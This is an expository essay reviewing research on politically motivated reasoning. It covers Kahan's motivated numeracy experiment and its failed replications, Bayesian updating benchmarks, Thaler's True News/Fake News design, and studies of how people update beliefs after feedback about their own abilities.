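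"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" suggests that everyone starts with a quick impression of the data. A Democrat whose impression is that the ban reduced crime stops there. One whose impression is that the ban increased crime has a reason to look again, but is likely to discover a mistake only if numerate. On this account, skill helps people mainly when it leads to an answer they like. The results also count against a simpler explanation, that people gave their party's answer without looking at the numbers. If they had, the less numerate would have done as well as the numerate whenever their party's answer was correct.

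Kahan argues that citizens risk more by offending their friends than by being wrong. According to the 2017 paper, this applies only to the few facts that have become badges of group membership. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. When a fact does become a badge, people need no scientific knowledge to find out what their friends think, but those with more knowledge are better at finding evidence for their friends' view. Kahan and colleagues call this reasoning expressively rational, because it helps people show their commitment to their group. They conclude that better science teaching won't end such disputes, and that the remedy is to keep facts from becoming badges.

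The experiment didn't test this part of the argument. Participants answered an online survey that their friends would presumably never see, and Kahan and colleagues didn't vary the social stakes. People might protect their social standing out of habit, even in private, but the results would look the same if they were protecting a cherished opinion for some other reason.

### Party or prior belief

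Swapping the headings is a form of outcome switching, so the main objection to that method applies here too. A result that clashes with people's politics usually also clashes with what they already believe about guns. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that people reason differently about surprising information even when politics has nothing to do with it.

Checking a surprising result more carefully can be sensible. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a study of gun bans will find that they reduce crime, and knows that a first glance at such a table is right 70% of the time. If the glance suggests that the ban reduced crime, the reader can be 90% confident in that reading. If it suggests that the ban increased crime, the reader can be only 37% confident and has a good reason to look again. Since a second look mostly helps people who are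 good with numbers, the gap would grow with numeracy even if nobody wanted to reach a particular conclusion, so both explanations predict this pattern.

In Kahan and colleagues' study, a person with average politics and numeracy was 26 points more likely to read the gun control table correctly when it showed that a ban increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people on both sides expected a ban to be ineffective. If so, expectations affected how people read the table regardless of party.

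Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 American adults and asked them beforehand what effect they expected from the cream or the ban. The partisan gap did not reliably grow with numeracy. But the more numerate participants were, the more their accuracy depended on whether the data matched their expectations, even for the skin cream, which isn't a political issue. This seems to favour prior beliefs over party loyalty as the explanation, but Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis. Participants also read the skin cream data correctly less often when it agreed with their expectations (37%) than when it didn't (61%), which neither explanation predicts.

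### Comparing partisans with Bayes' rule

Kahan and colleagues asked people what the table showed but did not ask whether it had changed their minds about guns. Someone can misread a table without changing their opinion, or read it correctly and not believe it. Tappin and colleagues therefore measured beliefs directly and compared them with a Bayesian benchmark.

In their first study, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half would please Democrats and half would please Republicans. One was that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each rating, participants saw a signal, "true" or "false", that they knew was right two-thirds of the time. Later they rated all the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw "true" should have moved to 75%, because the signal doubles the odds from 3:2 to 3:1.

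Participants also took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. High scorers ended up closer to the benchmark than low scorers. Low scorers moved too far after signals that were unwelcome to their party and not far enough after welcome ones. High scorers responded relatively more to welcome signals, which on its own would look like stronger bias but here made them more accurate.

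People in the first study might have doubted the stated reliability of the signals. In a second study, Tappin and colleagues told 1,004 people only that the signals were right more often than not, asked them to estimate how often, and used each person's estimate to calculate their benchmark. This time most people changed their beliefs much less than the benchmark required, but high scorers again came closer to it.

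The associations were small but appeared in both studies. They are good evidence that analytic people are not generally worse at updating their political beliefs, but weaker evidence against Kahan's explanation, which is about how people use their skill to interpret complicated evidence. A one-word signal leaves almost nothing to interpret. Tappin and colleagues also note that none of their statements concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control. Participants showed little political bias of any kind, so analytic thinking had little to magnify.

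An earlier experiment by Kahan, which Tappin and colleagues describe, left more room for interpretation. Kahan told participants that the Cognitive Reflection Test measured open-minded thinking. He told some that believers in climate change tended to score higher on it, and others that sceptics did. Participants thought the test was more valid when they were told their own side scored higher, and the two sides disagreed most among those who had scored highest themselves. But the objection about prior beliefs applies here too, because someone convinced that the evidence for climate change is strong has a reason to doubt a test of good thinking on which sceptics do better.

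### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers have reproduced the partisan gap much more often than its growth with numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found signs of motivated reasoning in general but could not reproduce its growth with numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, had the same result with 746 Western Europeans who read data about immigration.

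*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, is the largest of these replications, with 3,000 people recruited and an analysis plan published in advance. Yu and Opfer report that Persson and colleagues found no general tendency for the effect of people's politics to grow with numeracy, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand describe the results as mixed.

Kahan and Peters replied to early failures by arguing that small samples of whoever was available could not represent typical Americans. To meet this criticism, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a panel that represents the American population and that one of the original researchers agreed was suitable. Each of the 2,355 participants read a table that presented the original numbers as data about gun control, health care,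 illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, but numeracy helped almost exactly as much with unwelcome answers as welcome ones, so the gap didn't grow with numeracy. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the pattern was closer to the reverse of the original result, with a gap of 19 points among less numerate participants and 2 points among more numerate ones. But fewer than 500 people read about gun control, and this difference could be due to chance.

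Stagnaro and colleagues mention one independent team that did reproduce the partisan gap's growth with numeracy, in an Australian sample, and two others besides Persson's that got mixed results. But in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and found no significant partisan gap. The gap therefore seems to depend on the topic. Its growth with numeracy may have been a chance result in the original study, or it may occur only under conditions nobody has yet identified.

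### Paying people for the right answer

Some of the remaining gap may come from people misreporting what they think the table shows. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked whether partisans believe their own answers to factual questions. People who oppose the president often describe the economy as worse than the president's supporters do. Some of them may know the right answer, or be able to work it out, but answer as they do to show which side they are on.

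Researchers can test this by paying people for correct answers. Payment gives people no new information, so if it narrows the gap between the parties, some of the answers given without payment can't have been people's best judgment.

Two of the three researchers later applied this idea to the gun control table. They showed participants the table, took it away, and then offered a random half of them ten cents for reporting its result correctly. The offer could therefore affect what people reported but not how they had read the numbers. The researchers grouped people by their opinion of concealed handguns instead of by party, and the main analysis covered 1,290 people who had passed a short numeracy test.

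Without payment, people were more likely to report a result correctly if they liked it, by 12 points among supporters of concealed handguns and 14 points among opponents. Payment eliminated the gap among opponents, because more of them reported the unwelcome result correctly. It did not narrow the gap among supporters, which was 14 points with payment. A third experiment, in which everyone saw an unwelcome result, found a similar but smaller effect. Payment raised the share of correct answers from 26% to 33% among opponents and made no difference among supporters.

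The opponents' answers had partly expressed their loyalties or hopes, though they hadn't necessarily lied. Many people probably weren't sure what the table had shown and guessed the answer they preferred. Ten cents may have been enough to make them guess more evenly or think back more carefully. In the third experiment, only 13% of unpaid participants were certain of their answer to the gun control question, and 10% were both certain and wrong.

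A gap that remains after payment is harder to interpret, because the supporters may really have misread the table, as Kahan's explanation predicts, or ten cents may have been too little to make them say something they disliked. The researchers could not explain why payment affected only one side, and other comparisons of the two sides don't suggest an obvious reason. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston found little evidence that liberals and conservatives differ in how prone they are to politically motivated reasoning, according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined it.

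Payment also didn't make people accept the results they reported. Paid participants who correctly reported an unwelcome result rated the study more than a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who correctly reported a welcome one. The lower ratings may reflect bias or ordinary doubt about a surprising result.

### What is left of the original claim

The partisan gap has replicated best. It appears in several countries and on several topics, although in the most representative sample it was 9 points, compared with 25 to 45 in the original. Differences in prior belief don't seem to account for all of it. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the policy, participants were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and a further 6 points more likely when it matched their prior belief. This is the best evidence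 from these experiments that politics has an effect of its own, but it isn't conclusive. Survey questions measure beliefs imperfectly, so some of the 8 points may reflect beliefs that the questions missed. Participants also weren't paid for accuracy, so some of the 8 points may reflect insincere answers.

The claim that numerate people are the most biased has not held up. The original experiment depended on that result to distinguish motive from lack of skill, because a partisan gap that stays the same size at every level of numeracy doesn't clearly support either explanation. If poor numeracy were the only cause, the gap should have shrunk as numeracy rose, and across the five topics it did not.

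This also weakens the argument that education can't help. In the representative sample, people who were better with numbers were more likely to read even unwelcome data correctly. Clearer presentation may help too. When Yu and Opfer drew the numbers as proportions of a line instead of printing them in a table, the share of correct answers rose from 43% to 56%, and the benefit was about the same for guns as for skin cream. Better numeracy and clearer presentation wouldn't remove a motive, but both would reduce the number of people who get the wrong answer.

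Kahan's theory also drew on surveys in which the most educated or scientifically literate partisans disagreed most about climate change and some other issues. The failed replications don't affect those surveys, but motivated reasoning is only one possible explanation for the pattern. Well-informed partisans may have seen more of the evidence that divides the parties, as in Benoît and Dubra's account of experts. The pattern may also be less general than it seems. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little disagreement between the parties on most of a wide range of contentious scientific topics. People who reasoned better were generally more likely to accept the scientific view.

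## News messages that carry no information

In the gun control experiments, it was hard to separate what people wanted to believe from what they already believed. Thaler avoided this problem by sending each person messages they considered exactly as likely to be true as false. If people still trust the welcome messages more, a directional motive is a likely cause.

### A guess, a message and a judgment

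Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. In one question, he told participants that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. He expected Republicans to want the answer to be high and Democrats to want it to be low.

Participants first gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They earned points towards a chance of winning $10 and lost one point for every unit of error, so the median was the best number to give. Each participant then read a message that the answer was greater than their guess, or a message that it was less. A computer randomly chose whether the message came from True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which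 source they had, and rated the chance that it was True News from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. They again earned the most by reporting what they believed, and they learned the correct answers only at the end.

Suppose Frank, a Republican, guesses 56 and thinks the two sources equally likely. He then faces four possibilities, each with a probability of one quarter:

| True answer | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
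| Above 56 | True News | Greater than 56 |
| Above 56 | Fake News | Less than 56 |
| Below 56 | True News | Less than 56 |
| Below 56 | Fake News | Greater than 56 |

"Greater than 56" appears in two of the four cases, once from each source, so Frank is still 50% confident that the message came from True News. The same is true of "less than 56". If he had started at 60%, either message would have left him at 60%.

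A strong prior makes no difference. If Frank were convinced that murder had soared, he might guess 80, but the message would then compare the answer with 80, and he would still think the answer equally likely to be above or below it. Caution makes no difference either, because cautious people treat a likelihood ratio as closer to 1 than it is, and here it is already 1. Someone who clings too firmly to a first opinion of the source will do so equally after either message. These habits can raise or lower trust in general, but they can't make a welcome message more believable than an unwelcome one.

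### The size of the motive

Thaler's equation is the earlier formula with a motive factor, written in logarithms so that its terms add instead of multiplying:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + *φ* × (*m*<sub>true</sub> − *m*<sub>fake</sub>)

The odds here are the odds that the message came from True News. As before, the motive depends on how attractive each answer is (*m*) and how susceptible the person is to such feelings (*φ*). The middle term, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is zero because the ratio is 1. For a Bayesian, *φ* is also zero, so only the prior remains.

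About 1,000 Americans passed the attention checks, and 897 of them preferred one party to the other. On political topics, these people thought messages that favoured their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

If people start at even odds and the two kinds of message have equal and opposite effects, a 9-point gap means trust of 54.5% after a welcome message and 45.5% after an unwelcome one. Those are odds of 1.2 to 1 and 1 to 1.2, so the motive factor is 1.2. Thaler also measured the gap directly in log odds, as 0.453. Half of that gap applies to each message, which gives a motive factor of e^0.227, or about 1.25. This estimate is higher because log odds give more weight to answers near 0% and 100%. By either estimate, wanting a message to be true had about as much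 effect as a tip from somebody who is right 55% of the time.

Even a motive this weak can divide people who read the same message. Suppose Julia, a Democrat, also guesses 56, and both she and Frank read that the answer is greater. Trusting the source then means believing that the answer is above 56. With a motive factor of 1.25, Frank ends up 56% confident that it is and Julia 44%, though both began at 50% and the message gave them no information.

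### Which messages people trusted

The gap was clear on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate science, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. It also grew with partisanship. Thaler estimated it at 4 points for people who rated the two parties equally and 14 points for those who gave one party the top rating and the other the bottom one. Compared with messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted welcome political messages about 4 points more and unwelcome ones about 5 points less.

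People also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics, by 6 points, but not on neutral ones. The design would produce this difference if motivated reasoning had already pushed their guesses towards the answers they preferred. On a question about violent crime in Germany after nearly a million Syrian refugees arrived, Republicans guessed 288 crimes per 100,000 people on average and Democrats 239, when the answer was 228. A Republican who had guessed too high would get an unwelcome message from True News, that the answer was lower, and a welcome one from Fake News, that it was higher. Some of the difference remained after Thaler accounted for which party a message favoured, perhaps because members of the same party don't all want the same answers.

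Half the participants could revise their guesses after reading the message. They were more likely to follow it if it favoured their party. They were also more likely to follow a message that moved them away from the average guess than one that moved them towards it, so the messages left people further apart. Both differences disappeared once Thaler accounted for how much people trusted the source.

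Only a third of participants were told that the two sources were equally likely. The rest could reasonably suspect that True News was more common. If so, they could learn something about the answer from a message, but still nothing about which source had sent it. The gap in trust was 8.8 points in both groups.

Participants treated the messages as informative even with money at stake. They averaged about 66 points per judgment, but would have earned 75 by answering "5 in 10" every time.

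Thaler repeated the experiment in July 2019 with 982 new participants and an analysis plan registered in advance. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording but only 3.5 points on the other political questions. Three of the original topics (crime under Obama, gender, and media bias) no longer showed a clear effect. People again moved away from the average guess more readily than towards it. The effect therefore seems real, but 9 points is probably near the top of its range.

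### Hasty guesses and misunderstood sources

The argument depends on people having reported their true medians. Some may have given the mean instead, but this matters only if their beliefs were lopsided. Participants also gave upper and lower bounds, and the gap was at least as large for the third or so of guesses that lay exactly halfway between those bounds. Others might have guessed badly on purpose to earn more on the second question. Somebody who gives an answer that is far too high, such as 200, can be almost sure that "less than 200" comes from True News. But participants didn't know in the first round that a second question was coming, and their scores in that round were about the same as in later rounds.

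A harder objection is that the first guess may be hasty. Frank says 56, reads the message, thinks again and decides that murder probably rose by more than he had allowed. "Greater than 56" now looks more likely to him, so he can trust it without any bias in how he reads it. To produce the whole 9-point gap, people would only have to decide, on reflection, that there was a 55% chance that the true answer was on their party's side of their first guess. Thaler replies that people spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). This reply is weak because people's second thoughts could favour their party after either kind of message. A better test would be to ask people to reconsider their guess before they see any message.

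People may also have misunderstood Fake News. A Bayesian who thought it sent messages at random would still learn nothing about the source, since each source would be equally likely to send either message. But if Frank thinks fake news is hostile to Republicans, he has a good reason to trust a message that favours them. People who think this way should also have been more likely to follow a favourable message than an unfavourable one they trusted equally. Thaler found no clear sign of this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that some participants thought this way.

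Frank may instead trust "greater than 56" because it sounds like his existing belief that murder rose, whether or not he wants that to be true. Using the median rules out this explanation for someone who thinks in exact numbers, but not for someone who thinks only of "up" or "down". The best evidence against this explanation comes from a later study that used the same design on topics that have little to do with politics.

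### Good news is not enough

Thaler (2022), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, asked more than 1,500 people about topics such as infant mortality and childhood leukaemia survival. People who had made pessimistic guesses did not trust bad news noticeably more than optimists did. They would have trusted it more if people simply trusted news that matched their existing view.

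Participants did not favour pleasant messages either. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. In the same set of experiments, they rated news that suited their party 5.3 points more likely to be true, and they similarly favoured news that they had done well themselves. In a separate survey, most people expected good news to make others happier but not to bias them. These results are a problem for any account of belief utility in which people believe whatever makes them feel good. PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts* describes Danish research by Filip Kiil that raises the same problem. If people reject unwelcome facts to avoid distress, those who accept unpleasant feelings should be less partisan in their judgments, but Kiil did not find this.

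Kieren and Weber (2020) found in *Expectation Formation under Uninformative Signals* that people became more optimistic after desirable signals that carried no information, and more pessimistic after undesirable ones. The optimism alone would seem to contradict Thaler, but we wouldn't expect people who believe what they like to become more pessimistic. They may have mistaken a good-looking signal for good evidence. This mistake can't easily explain Thaler's political results, because the same word, "greater", pleases one party and displeases the other.

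### When the messages do carry information

Little and Nunnari point out that people rarely get political information as a statement that the truth is above or below their guess. These artificial messages allow a clean test of whether a motive exists, but they also remove everything that would normally compete with it.

Suppose a motive factor of 1.25 acts on people's belief in a political claim. One person starts at 80% and wants the claim to be true, and another starts at 20% and wants it to be false. After a report with no information, they move to 83% and 17%, so they polarize. After a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the claim, they move to 94% and 38%. The second person's motive has slightly weakened the report's effect, but both have moved towards the claim and the gap has narrowed from 60 points to 56. Thaler likewise expects precise information to make motivated people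 less polarized.

The effect of even a weak motive would build up if the motive acted with full force on every message, as Grace's did. Ten empty reports would take the same two people to 97% and 3%. The experiment couldn't show whether this happens, because participants received only one message on each question.

Thaler also tried to measure how much of people's disagreement motivated reasoning might explain. How much more participants trusted Republican-friendly messages than Democrat-friendly ones accounted for 13% of the variation in their first guesses. Age, gender, race, education, income, religion and how their state had voted together accounted for 7%. But party loyalty also affects what people read and whom they talk to, so we can't attribute all of the 13% to motivated reasoning. Strong partisans were also too sure of their guesses. The ranges they considered 50% likely to contain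 the answer did so 44% of the time, compared with 49% for moderates. Choosing one-sided news could also cause this overconfidence.

Studies with more informative material find that party matters less. Angelucci and Prat (2024) showed true and fake news stories to 15,000 Americans in 11 monthly surveys. When people had to choose between a true story and a fake one, 47% confidently chose the true one, 3% confidently chose the fake one and the rest were unsure. Whether a story suited a person's party affected the choice, but the effect was as little as a tenth of that of socioeconomic differences. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) gave people informative signals about political facts. They updated their beliefs by about 73% as much as Bayes' rule required and were only modestly biased towards what they already believed.

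Feedback may reduce the bias further. Participants in *The Fake News Effect* showed the same bias in every round, but they never found out during the experiment which messages had been false. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), partisans who got feedback started out biased and then learned to trust credible sources regardless of party. They learned less well when the sources' reliability was more uncertain.

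### Changing the motive itself

Researchers can also try to change how much people want a conclusion, instead of removing the information. Merola designed an experiment to do this without mentioning politics. More than 2,000 Americans answered a first survey, and about a week later Merola gave most of them false feedback on it. Some were told that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Some were told that their answers resembled other people's and others that they didn't. A control group got neither kind of feedback. Merola aimed to change two needs that may tie people to a party, the need to think well of themselves and the need to belong.

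Participants then played a ten-round game, adapted from Hill's, in which they were paid for accuracy and received signals that were probably but not certainly right. Five rounds were about a fact Democrats would dislike, on unemployment under Biden and Trump, and the other five were about a fact Republicans would dislike, on the deficit under Trump and Obama. If people resist unwelcome facts to protect their self-esteem or sense of belonging, participants whose pride was hurt or who felt they didn't fit in should have learned more slowly from the signals.

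Bayesians might react to the feedback too. Someone who hears that they did badly, or that most people disagree with them, has a reason to be less sure of their opinions. This should make them more open to new evidence, so slower learning after bad feedback would be good evidence of a motive. Faster learning would be harder to interpret, because Bayesians might also learn faster. Merola's 2024 conference abstract describes the design and planned analysis but reports no results, and Durham University's *Staff profile* of Merola lists no later article on the experiment.

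In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) created new loyalties by giving more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and then randomly putting them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team (described by the Association for Psychological Science in *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*). Participants judged whether statements were true, such as a claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the teams were random, members of one had no more reason than members of the other to believe such a claim. Team members were still more likely to accept statements that flattered their own team and to reject those that flattered the other.

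This is strong evidence that prior knowledge isn't needed for a partisan tilt. It is less clear that people came to believe the flattering statements, since they may only have been showing support for their team. With real loyalties, the difficulty is that anything that stirs them up may also carry information. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports that evidence persuades partisans less when the political setting is hostile. Hostility may strengthen their wish to defend their side, but it may also give them a reason to trust the other side less.

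In Little and Nunnari's experiments, seeing a party's endorsement first did not change how people read arguments, but knowing which side they would have to argue did. About half of that effect appeared in people's opinions while they were still reading, before they wrote anything. They did not clearly remember the facts that helped their side better than other facts, but they were more likely to use them in their arguments if they had known their side from the start. Little and Nunnari suggest that motivated reasoning may therefore be more common among politicians and activists, who argue for a living, than among ordinary voters. Their first study may also have differed from the one with Spain and Greece because people had more information in the first, where they read real arguments about ballot measures, while few Americans know how many Nobel Prizes Greece has won.

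## Feedback about one's own intelligence: beliefs valued for themselves

Thaler's participants favoured news that they had done well, as well as news that suited their party. Economists often study this wish to think well of oneself by giving people feedback on a test. They can ask participants how likely they think it is that they did well, give them feedback, and calculate how far it should change their estimate. The researchers tell participants how often the feedback is right, so they don't have to guess what participants believe about the source.

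### A signal that is right two times in three

*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) describes an experiment with 326 students at New York University. They took a five-minute quiz on maths and English, then estimated the chance that they had scored in the top 15%. To explain the feedback, Coutts told them that three gremlins knew whether they had, and that two always told the truth and one always lied. Three times, the computer picked a gremlin at random to say yes or no, and the students gave a new estimate.

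Suppose Maya starts out 40% confident that she is in the top 15%, or odds of 2 to 3. A "yes" is twice as likely if she is in the top 15% as if she isn't, so it should double her odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. A "no" should halve her original odds to 1 to 3, or 25%. One of each should leave her at 40%.

If she takes good news at full strength but bad news at half strength, a "yes" multiplies her odds by 2 and a "no" divides them by only 1.4 (the square root of 2). After one of each, she has moved from 40% to 49%. Her rival Leo also starts at 40% but hopes she has failed, so he takes the "no" at full strength and the "yes" at half strength, and ends at 32%. Unequal responses to good and bad news could therefore polarize people who see the same evidence and agree about how accurate it is.

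### Who gives more weight to good news

Two well-known studies found that people respond differently to good and bad news about themselves. In one of them, *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people feedback on their intelligence and looks. People who received good news responded much as Bayes' rule requires. Those who received bad news took little account of how strong it was, responded less predictably and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral comparison task, the direction of the news made no difference.

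Möbius and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Self-Confidence*, found that people gave much more weight to positive feedback about their abilities than to negative feedback, and changed their beliefs too little in response to either. Both biases were much weaker when the feedback had no bearing on people's self-image. The researchers also changed some people's beliefs about their ability, which affected whether they entered a competition. The effect was similar in more and less biased people, so those with a flattering view of themselves don't seem to correct for it when they make decisions.

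Other researchers have found the reverse. In *Does self-relevance affect information processing?*, Ertac (2011) reports that people gave too much weight to unfavourable feedback on their own performance, unless they started out confident. When the information wasn't about them, their errors were smaller and had no consistent direction.

Coutts also found that bad news carried more weight, but compared the quiz with events unrelated to ability. Students judged the results of dice rolls and whether they had guessed a past day's temperature correctly. Some judged another student's quiz result instead of their own. In the table, a weight of 1 means people responded to a signal as strongly as Bayes' rule requires.

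| Event | Weight on "yes" | Weight on "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Own quiz score in the top 15% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Another student's score in the top 15% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Correct guess about the temperature | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Specified result with two dice | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Specified result with four dice | 0.40 | 0.89 |

The gap between the weights was even larger for dice, so the first two rows don't by themselves show that students were unduly harsh on themselves. Standing to win $80 if an event occurred also made no difference.

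Coutts suggests that the mix of signals might explain the pattern. Most of the events were unlikely, so 63% of the signals were "no", and students seemed to give less weight to whichever answer they had heard less often. In the last round, those who had heard "no" twice and "yes" once gave a weight of 0.97 to "no" and 0.31 to "yes". Those who had heard "yes" twice and "no" once gave 0.56 to "no" and 0.86 to "yes". Coutts noticed this only after seeing the data. It could help explain Ertac's result, since favourable signals were less common in that experiment too. It explains less well the two studies that found a preference for good news, because their signals were balanced on average and the bias was weak or absent in neutral tasks.

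Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, tested people on a question unrelated to self-image. In London and Berlin, 222 people watched a computer draw balls from one of two urns and judged which urn it was using. Some would receive £10 if it was the first urn and 10p if it was the second. Everyone knew the urns' contents and the prior probabilities, and people with a stake saw the same kinds of draws as people without one.

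People in this position may understate their belief in the outcome they want, because betting on the second urn lets them earn something for accuracy if they don't get the £10. This could hide wishful thinking, so Barron also asked participants to report probabilities they already knew, such as the 75% chance that a random number from 1 to 100 would be 75 or lower. Their answers showed how far each person's reports differed from their beliefs. With or without a correction for this difference, Barron found no preference for good news, and average beliefs were close to the Bayesian benchmark.

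Money can still lead people to different conclusions when the evidence is more ambiguous. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) describes an experiment in which people predicted an asset's future price from charts of its past price. Whatever they predicted, some would receive more money if the price was high and others if it was low, and everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those who gained from high prices predicted significantly higher prices. Differences in prior knowledge or trust can't easily explain this result, because the payments gave people their reason to hope for a high or low price. The bias was smaller when the chart left less room for doubt, which may be why it did not appear with Barron's urns, whose contents were known.

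### Room for interpretation

When people are unsure where feedback comes from, they can interpret its source as well as its content. Qiao describes several recent experiments on this. Avtar and Ballyk (2026) gave people a message about themselves from one of two sources and asked how likely it was to have come from the more informative one. Their answers leaned in the flattering direction, especially when knowing the source mattered more for working out the truth. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave people feedback that depended on both their own performance and a teammate's. Participants distorted their beliefs about both in ways that protected their opinion of their own ability. Beliefs about a colleague can therefore help people protect another belief, just as beliefs about a scientist's honesty can.

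Vague feedback does not always make people more biased. According to Qiao, participants in Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) responded most unequally to good and bad news when they knew exactly how accurate the feedback was. When they didn't know its accuracy, the difference disappeared. People may give little weight to any news, good or bad, when they can't tell how accurate it is. Bolte and Fan (2024) also warn against assuming that people who interpret feedback in a flattering way have changed their beliefs about themselves. Their participants were more likely to think that two identical reports were independent if the reports were favourable, yet their opinions of their own performance showed no significant bias.

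### What people remember a month later

Most of these experiments measure beliefs within minutes of the news. Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on how their IQ test results compared with other people's, and also measured some participants' beliefs a month later. Bad news initially lowered people's opinion of their performance, but this effect faded, while the effect of good news lasted. People were also worse at recalling unfavourable feedback. A one-hour experiment could therefore show no bias in how participants respond to bad news, even if they later forget it.

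In politics, the same habit could divide people who had responded to mixed evidence in the same way. If a supporter of the death penalty gradually forgets the study that found no deterrence, and an opponent forgets the study that found it, each will remember only the study that supports their own view. Both might then apply Bayes' rule to what they remember. Zimmermann studied memories of a personal test result, so this is an extrapolation.

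Forgetting bad news makes people more optimistic on average only if they underestimate how much they forget. Suppose Maya has an even chance of getting a bad result, and forgets bad results 60% of the time. In 80 cases out of 100 she will recall no bad result, either because there wasn't one (50 cases) or because she has forgotten it (30 cases). If she knows her own habits, she should then be only 62.5% confident that there was no bad result. In the other 20 cases she remembers the bad result, so her confidence is zero. Her average confidence is therefore 0.8 × 62.5%, or 50%, the same as before. Bénabou and Tirole have modelled people who allow for their own forgetting to different degrees.

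### Why a false belief might be worth having

Bénabou and Tirole argue that people want some beliefs because they are pleasant, such as thinking oneself clever or expecting a happy future, and others because they are useful. Students who think they have talent may work harder, which helps if they would otherwise give up too soon. People who believe in their own abilities may also persuade others more easily, because they don't have to hide doubts. To sustain such beliefs, people can avoid information, explain it away or forget it. They can also treat their own behaviour as evidence, for example by giving to charity and concluding that they are generous.

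Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed in 2005 that beliefs balance the pleasure of expecting a good future against the harm of acting on expectations that are too optimistic. Someone who is too optimistic about an investment will enjoy thinking about the profits but put too much money into it. Some optimism is still worthwhile, because a small error usually does little damage to a decision that was close to the best one.

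A much simpler model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of *p* that a claim is true, and a person can hold any belief *q*. The person chooses *q* to maximise

*v* × *q* − *k* × (*q* − *p*)²

Here *v* is how much the person gains from being certain that the claim is true instead of certain that it is false. It is negative for someone who would prefer the claim to be false. The number *k* measures how costly it is to depart from the evidence. Raising *q* slightly brings a benefit at the rate *v* and adds to the cost at the rate 2*k*(*q* − *p*). The best belief is the one at which these are equal:

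*q* = *p* + *v*/2*k*

Suppose Maya and Leo are each estimating Maya's chance of winning a prize, and the evidence supports even odds. If *k* is 0.5, and *v* is +0.1 for Maya and −0.1 for Leo, Maya will be 60% confident that she will win and Leo will be 40% confident. Maya's extra 10 percentage points bring her a benefit of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.005. The first of those points has a much higher ratio of benefit to penalty, since it brings a benefit of 0.001 and a penalty of only 0.00005.

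The model explains why Maya and Leo disagree, but not why further evidence would push them apart. If news raises *p* to 75%, they move to 85% and 65%, and the gap stays the same. For their beliefs to diverge, the news must also change what they gain from a belief or how hard it is to hold. Mixed evidence might do this by giving both of them respectable arguments, which would make it easier to believe what they like. If *k* fell to 0.25 while *p* stayed at 50%, they would move to 70% and 30%. This would fit Kunda's view that people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want.

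In this model, motivated reasoning is rational in the sense that it serves a person's goals. Maya's belief is less accurate than it could be, but she is better off with it. Kahan's argument about climate change has the same structure, with *k* close to zero for a single voter and *v* large because friends' approval depends on the belief.

### Whether people are more accurate when mistakes cost more

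If people weigh the pleasure of a belief against the harm of being wrong, they should distort their beliefs less when mistakes do more harm. For example, making *k* ten times larger would bring Maya and Leo to 51% and 49%. Researchers can test this by paying people more for accuracy, as some have done with partisan questions.

The results give the theory little support. Mayraz varied the bonus for accurate predictions and found that the bias stayed the same size. In the gremlin experiment, Coutts paid $3, $10 or $20 for accuracy, and the amount made no clear difference to how people updated. In another paper on the same experiment, *Testing models of belief bias*, Coutts (2019) found that higher payments for accuracy raised the estimates people gave before they received any signals, in many cases moving them further from the truth.

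The payment method may explain this odd result. Participants reported a probability, and the computer then drew a number from 0 to 100. If the number was at least as high as their report, they had that percentage chance of winning the accuracy payment. If it was lower, they won the payment only if the event occurred. Honest reports give the best chance of winning, but the method also makes the event more attractive. Someone who thinks the event is impossible expects to win half the time, while someone who thinks it is certain expects to win every time. A larger prize therefore makes optimism more pleasant, but it also increases the money people can expect to lose by being too optimistic.

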